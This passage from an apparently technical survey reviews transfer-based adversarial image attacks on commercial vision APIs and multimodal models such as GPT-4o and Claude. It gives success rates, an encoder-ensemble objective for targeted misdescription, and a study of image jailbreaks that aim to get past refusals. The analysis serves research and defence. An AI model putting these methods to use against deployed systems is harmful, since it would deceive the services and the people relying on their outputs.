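| Hundreds | Train a copy if there are few classes | GFCS, including for targeted attacks, if scores are available | Select about three surrogates with TransQ, or with FiT for 200 queries in total, then make repeated tries |
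| Thousands | Train a copy, or use a query attack such as Square Attack with scores | Train copies with other architectures to enlarge the pool | Use a query attack on the pictures for which the ensemble fails |

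## Results against deployed systems

Almost all the success rates so far come from models that researchers ran on their own computers. An attacker facing a commercial service usually doesn't know its architecture, training data, preprocessing or list of labels. Researchers have misled such services with transfer attacks. Their reported success rates range from about 6% to 99%, partly because they define success differently.

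### Four cloud platforms and single surrogates

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four commercial image-labelling platforms: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They computed each adversarial example on one surrogate, so their results describe an attacker without an ensemble. The surrogates were trained to distinguish ten ImageNet classes, using about 500 pictures per class.

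The researchers varied the surrogate's architecture and depth, its training data, whether it started from a pretrained model, and which of nine attack algorithms they used. They applied each of the resulting 180 settings to the same 200 pictures, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. They then repeated the study with classifiers that label a face as male or female, leaving out Google because it didn't offer this function.

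Counting successful attacks requires deciding when a platform has made a mistake. For a picture of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" with a confidence of 91.7%, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. The expected label came third, but the answer is not wrong. The platforms' labels also differ from ImageNet's, so a platform might label a picture from the class "weapon" as "gun" or "knife".

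Mao and colleagues therefore looked through the labels each platform returned for the unaltered pictures and chose by hand the ones that fitted each class. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and Rekognition and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu. An example counted as misclassified if none of the remaining labels fitted the original class, and as matched if one fitted the wrong class that the surrogate had predicted. The table gives the averages over all settings with a ResNet surrogate.

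| Platform | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An attacker who picked one of these settings at random could expect about these rates. On Aliyun, more examples were matched than misclassified, so the platform must have returned both the right class and the wrong one for at least 3.3% of examples. The misclassification rates also include any pictures that a platform would have got wrong without an attack. Mao and colleagues advise against using the figures to rank the platforms, because the results depend on their ten classes and hand-made lists. The male and female labels need no such lists, and the average error rates for them ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

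The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of surrogate. Mao and colleagues estimated each factor's contribution with a regression, a statistical model that here adds their effects. A single gradient-sign step misled the platforms about 7 percentage points more often than its iterated form, which fits the earlier benchmark result that ten plain steps transfer worse than one. ResNet depth made no clear difference to object labels.

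Using a pretrained surrogate lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points but raised the matching rate by about 2 points. This mixed result is surprising because pretraining had made the surrogates more accurate, and so presumably more similar to the platforms' models. Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between models is hard to define.

An attacker with one surrogate can do much better than the average by choosing well. The regression predicts that a single gradient-sign step computed on VGG-16 would produce a misclassification rate of about 45% on Google. None of the nine algorithms used momentum, image transformations or an ensemble, so the averages probably understate what an attacker with these techniques could have achieved.

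### How much random noise achieves

Mao and colleagues also tried an attack without gradients. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by 0.1, which is about 25/255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. If the surrogate still classified the picture correctly, they drew a new pattern, up to 1,000 times.

| Platform | Average of the ResNet attacks | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
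| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |

The random patterns did better than the average attack on every platform. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the total size of the change (the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Its correlation with the misclassification rate was above 0.8, while the largest change to any one value had a correlation of at most 0.41. A random pattern moves every value by the full amount and so makes the largest total change that the limit allows. Several gradient attacks minimize the change needed to mislead the surrogate, and these transferred worst.

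The surrogate may have helped a little by filtering out patterns that did not mislead it. Measuring this would require sending the platforms unfiltered noise as well. A high misclassification rate on a commercial service doesn't show that the surrogate's gradient was useful unless noise of the same size causes clearly fewer errors.

### File formats and image size

A service also processes a picture before its model receives it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022; ICLR 2025 workshop) argues that researchers often overlook this when they test query attacks. In a typical experiment, the attack alters the numerical array that goes straight into the network. An attacker on a real service has to send an image file, often a JPEG, and JPEG compression discards part of the change. The service then resizes the picture to its model's input size.

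Scaling causes two problems for a query attack. The attacker has to search over far more values, because a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million, compared with 150,528 at the usual ImageNet size. Many of these values also have no effect. Bilinear interpolation, a common way to shrink a picture, calculates each new pixel from a few of the original ones and can leave others unused. If the attacker changes an unused pixel, the target's scores stay the same, so the estimated gradient there is zero.

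Wu and colleagues tested three query attacks on 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and up to 1,000 queries per image. The Square Attack and the Bandits Attack, which estimates gradients from scores, succeeded less often through a cloud service than on a local model. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images in both settings. The cloud service appears to have been DeepAPI, an imitation they built around standard public networks, so the experiment shows the effect of encoding and scaling but not of any protection a commercial provider might add.

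They did not test transfer attacks, which should be less affected. The attacker computes the gradient on the surrogate, so skipped pixels don't affect it. The attacker can also prepare for scaling and compression.

Transfer attacks also save time. Wu and colleagues give a typical response time of 0.5 to 2 seconds per query. At that speed, 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 pictures, sent one after another, would take 6 to 23 days. Sending one finished transfer example per picture would take 8 to 33 minutes.

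### Google Cloud Vision with one ResNet-50

In their comparison of transfer attacks, Zhao and colleagues also sent adversarial examples to Google Cloud Vision. They used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and 100 pictures per attack. They counted an attack as successful if Google's top label changed. The table shows five of the 24 attacks, with two ordinary ImageNet classifiers for comparison.

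| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 79.6% | 21.2% | 55% |
| Momentum | 85.7% | 31.4% | 61% |
| Random resizing (DIM) | 99.0% | 36.9% | 65% |
| IAA, which modifies the surrogate | 99.5% | 50.2% | 79% |
| GAPF, which trains a generator | 99.6% | 72.5% | 94% |

Zhao and colleagues warn that the Google column is not directly comparable with the others, because Google uses different labels. The test also used 100 pictures, so a rate of about 60% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. That is too wide to tell whether momentum or random resizing beats the plain attack on Google.

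The advantage of GAPF is too large to be due to chance. Three other attacks that train a generator reached 80% to 88%, while no attack without a generator exceeded 79%. Training the generator takes extra data and computation, and the resulting changes to the image are easier to see. In the user study, people rated images from the generator attacks lowest in visual quality. Mao and colleagues similarly found that larger total changes transfer better, even when the limit on each pixel value is the same.

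Changing Google's top label is therefore possible without a large pool of surrogates, but producing a chosen label takes more effort. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes a targeted attack on the same service that combined an ensemble of surrogates with queries. It succeeded after about 400 queries, which cost about 40 cents at $1 per thousand, while BASES needed 2.9 on average in its untargeted test on Google. The targeted attack was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

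### More surrogates against the same services

Testing whether extra surrogates help against a deployed system requires keeping the rest of the attack fixed. Yang and colleagues did this in comparing four fixed surrogates with SEA, which draws four from a pool of 20 at each step. Both versions used momentum and a budget of 16/255. The targets were Google Cloud Vision, Baidu Cloud Vision and two multimodal systems, Qwen and ChatGLM. They asked the multimodal systems for a one-word English label for each picture and counted a success if the word differed from the one for the original picture.

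| Surrogates | Eight local classifiers, average | Qwen | ChatGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 4 | 72.6% | 40% | 39% |
| A changing 4 from a pool of 20 | 88.4% | 52% | 50% |

The larger pool added 12 points on Qwen and 11 on ChatGLM, compared with 16 on the local classifiers. Each test on a service used only 100 pictures, and a 12-point difference between two separate samples of that size could be chance. But Yang and colleagues report that SEA also did better on the Google and Baidu services, so the larger pool probably helps.

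The success rates are harder to interpret because the new word may be a near-synonym of the old one, as in the BASES test on Google. A language model may also produce different words when asked the same question again. Sending each unaltered picture twice would show how often that happens. These problems affect both rows of the table, so they cast more doubt on the 40% and 52% than on the difference between them.

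### Image encoders as surrogates for multimodal systems

Chuan Liu and colleagues achieved the highest success rates on commercial systems when they extended their scaling study to multimodal models. They first attacked three small public systems, using the image classifiers from their earlier experiments as surrogates. Success again rose with the number of surrogates, but the multimodal systems were harder to mislead than ordinary classifiers.

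They then used 12 public CLIP-type encoders as surrogates. As in the earlier test on BLIP2 and LLaVA, the attacker needs surrogates only for the system's image encoder. If that encoder represents a picture of a house as a cat, the language model will tend to describe a cat, regardless of the model's size.

Commercial developers often don't disclose which encoder they use. The attack relies on the assumption that different encoders share weaknesses, because all of them have learned to recognise cats and other common objects. To exploit this, the attacker picks a target picture $x_{\text{target}}$, such as a photograph of a cat, and solves

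$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \cos\big(e_k(x'),\, e_k(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $e_k(x')$ is the vector that encoder $k$ produces for the altered picture and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This requires no list of labels, so an attacker can aim for any object of which they have a picture.

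The experiment used 100 pictures and the same five targets as before (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). Chuan Liu and colleagues asked each system to describe each altered picture. They asked a GPT model whether the description mentioned the target object, and counted the attack as successful if the model answered yes. The table shows averages over the five targets, calculated from their results.

| System | Average at 8/255 | Average at 16/255 | Cat at 16/255 | Car at 16/255 |
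|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 99% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 92% | 50% |
| Hunyuan | 47% | 84% | 95% | 53% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 98% | 54% |
| Three public systems, average | 40% | 80% | 91% | 50% |

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 86% of the time on average. Chuan Liu and colleagues summarise the result as over 90%, which is true for cats, ships and birds but not for deer (89%) or cars (52%). Halving the budget reduced the average to 47%. The commercial systems were about as easy to mislead as the three whose parameters are public, so keeping the parameters secret gave no obvious protection against this attack.

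The measure of success is also generous, because a description counts even if it mentions the original object too or notes that the picture looks distorted. Chuan Liu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, under which an attack fails if the description mentions noise, poor quality or signs of editing. At 8/255, success rates were about 10% lower under this measure, though still above 30% for most targets.

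The success rate is also hard to interpret because the perturbation may add a faint image of the target to the picture. With more surrogates, the perturbations looked more like the target object. At 64/255, four times the larger budget in the table, they showed cat fur and deer antlers. Chuan Liu and colleagues note that as the budget grows, the original picture matters less and the attack turns into image generation. A system that mentions a cat at 16/255 may therefore be partly right about what the picture now contains. Asking people to describe the same altered pictures would show how much this explains the success rate.

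The similar averages across nine systems from different developers suggest that the weakness was widespread in 2024, when the systems in the table were current. The results don't establish that the attack works on 2026 models. Newer systems may process pictures differently, or their developers may have trained them on adversarial examples, but attackers can also use newer public encoders.

### When the surrogates are complete vision-language models

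Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) report a very different result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They looked for images that would make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Images optimised on one or several complete models worked on those models but mostly failed on others, even when a surrogate had the same image encoder or language model as the target. The exceptions were models almost identical to a surrogate, such as versions saved at different points in the same training run.

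The two studies are compatible because their attacks have different goals. Encoders must learn to recognise cats, so separately trained encoders are likely to respond to some of the same features. Whether a model complies with a harmful request depends on how its language model processes the encoder's output, and two models may do this quite differently even if they share an encoder. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the results of both studies.

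For an attacker, the number of surrogates therefore matters less than whether they share the relevant weakness with the target. Attacks built on twelve encoders changed the image descriptions produced by many commercial systems, while those built on an ensemble of complete models usually failed to change another model's behavior.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The table shows how much the tests on deployed systems differ. The BASES row refers to Cai and colleagues' test on Google.

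| Test | Surrogates | Budget | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, Google | One | Varies by attack | No confident label fits the original class | 23% on average |
| Zhao and colleagues, Google | One | 16/255 | The top label changes | 55% to 94% |
| BASES, Google | 20, plus queries | 12/255 | The top label changes | 91% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen | 4 at a time from 20 | 16/255 | The one-word label changes | 52% |
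| Chuan Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o | 12 encoders | 16/255 | The description mentions the chosen object | 86% on average |

Studies define success differently, so the same answer can raise the success rate in one study and lower it in another. Suppose an attack on the baseball picture lowers Rekognition's confidence in "Sports" from 91.7% to 85% and leaves the other labels unchanged. The attack succeeds under the rule that Zhao and colleagues used, because the top label is now "Sphere". It fails under the rule of Mao and colleagues, because "Baseball" still has a confidence of 78.9%. It also fails under the rule of Chuan Liu and colleagues unless the answer mentions the object the attacker chose.

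The difference between 23% and 94% on Google therefore doesn't show that attacks became four times as effective. The 23% is an average over many settings, including weak ones, under a strict rule, while the 94% is the best of 24 attacks under a lenient rule. Google may also have changed its model between the two tests, since providers can update a service without telling users.

The 86% on GPT-4o is for a targeted attack, which is normally harder than an untargeted one. But the five targets are common objects that any encoder recognises, and the description only has to mention the target, so this isn't necessarily the strongest result in the table. An attack that had to produce one exact label from Google's long list would be much harder.

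Suya and colleagues object that earlier surveys group attacks by method and overlook differences in what the attacker knows. For commercial services, researchers also judge the answers in different ways, which makes results even harder to compare across studies. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the target, the pictures and the rule for success stay the same. The clearest evidence that a larger pool helps against deployed systems is therefore the gain of 11 to 12 points from SEA, although success rates in that test are lower than in several others.

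### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Researchers carried out all these attacks, and people who attack deployed systems for gain may work differently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that the available evidence suggests such attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against the attacks in the research literature.

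The noise experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests why simple tactics may be enough. An attacker who only wants a platform to overlook an object can add noise, crop the picture or cover part of it, and try again if that fails, all without a surrogate. The attacker also may not care whether the change is visible, as long as the picture still serves its purpose. Most research assumes a small perturbation budget, and that assumption causes much of the difficulty of finding good surrogates.

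However, the evidence on real attackers can include only attacks that someone noticed. A pure transfer attack leaves no series of failed attempts, so if it works, there may be nothing to investigate. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against common use of these attacks than against rare use by skilled people.

Gradients are most useful for goals that simple tactics can't achieve. Noise may keep a classifier from recognizing a house, but it's very unlikely to make a multimodal system describe a cat instead. Not every attacker with such a goal has to compute gradients, because one person with access to many surrogates can compute a universal perturbation and publish it for others to add to their own pictures.
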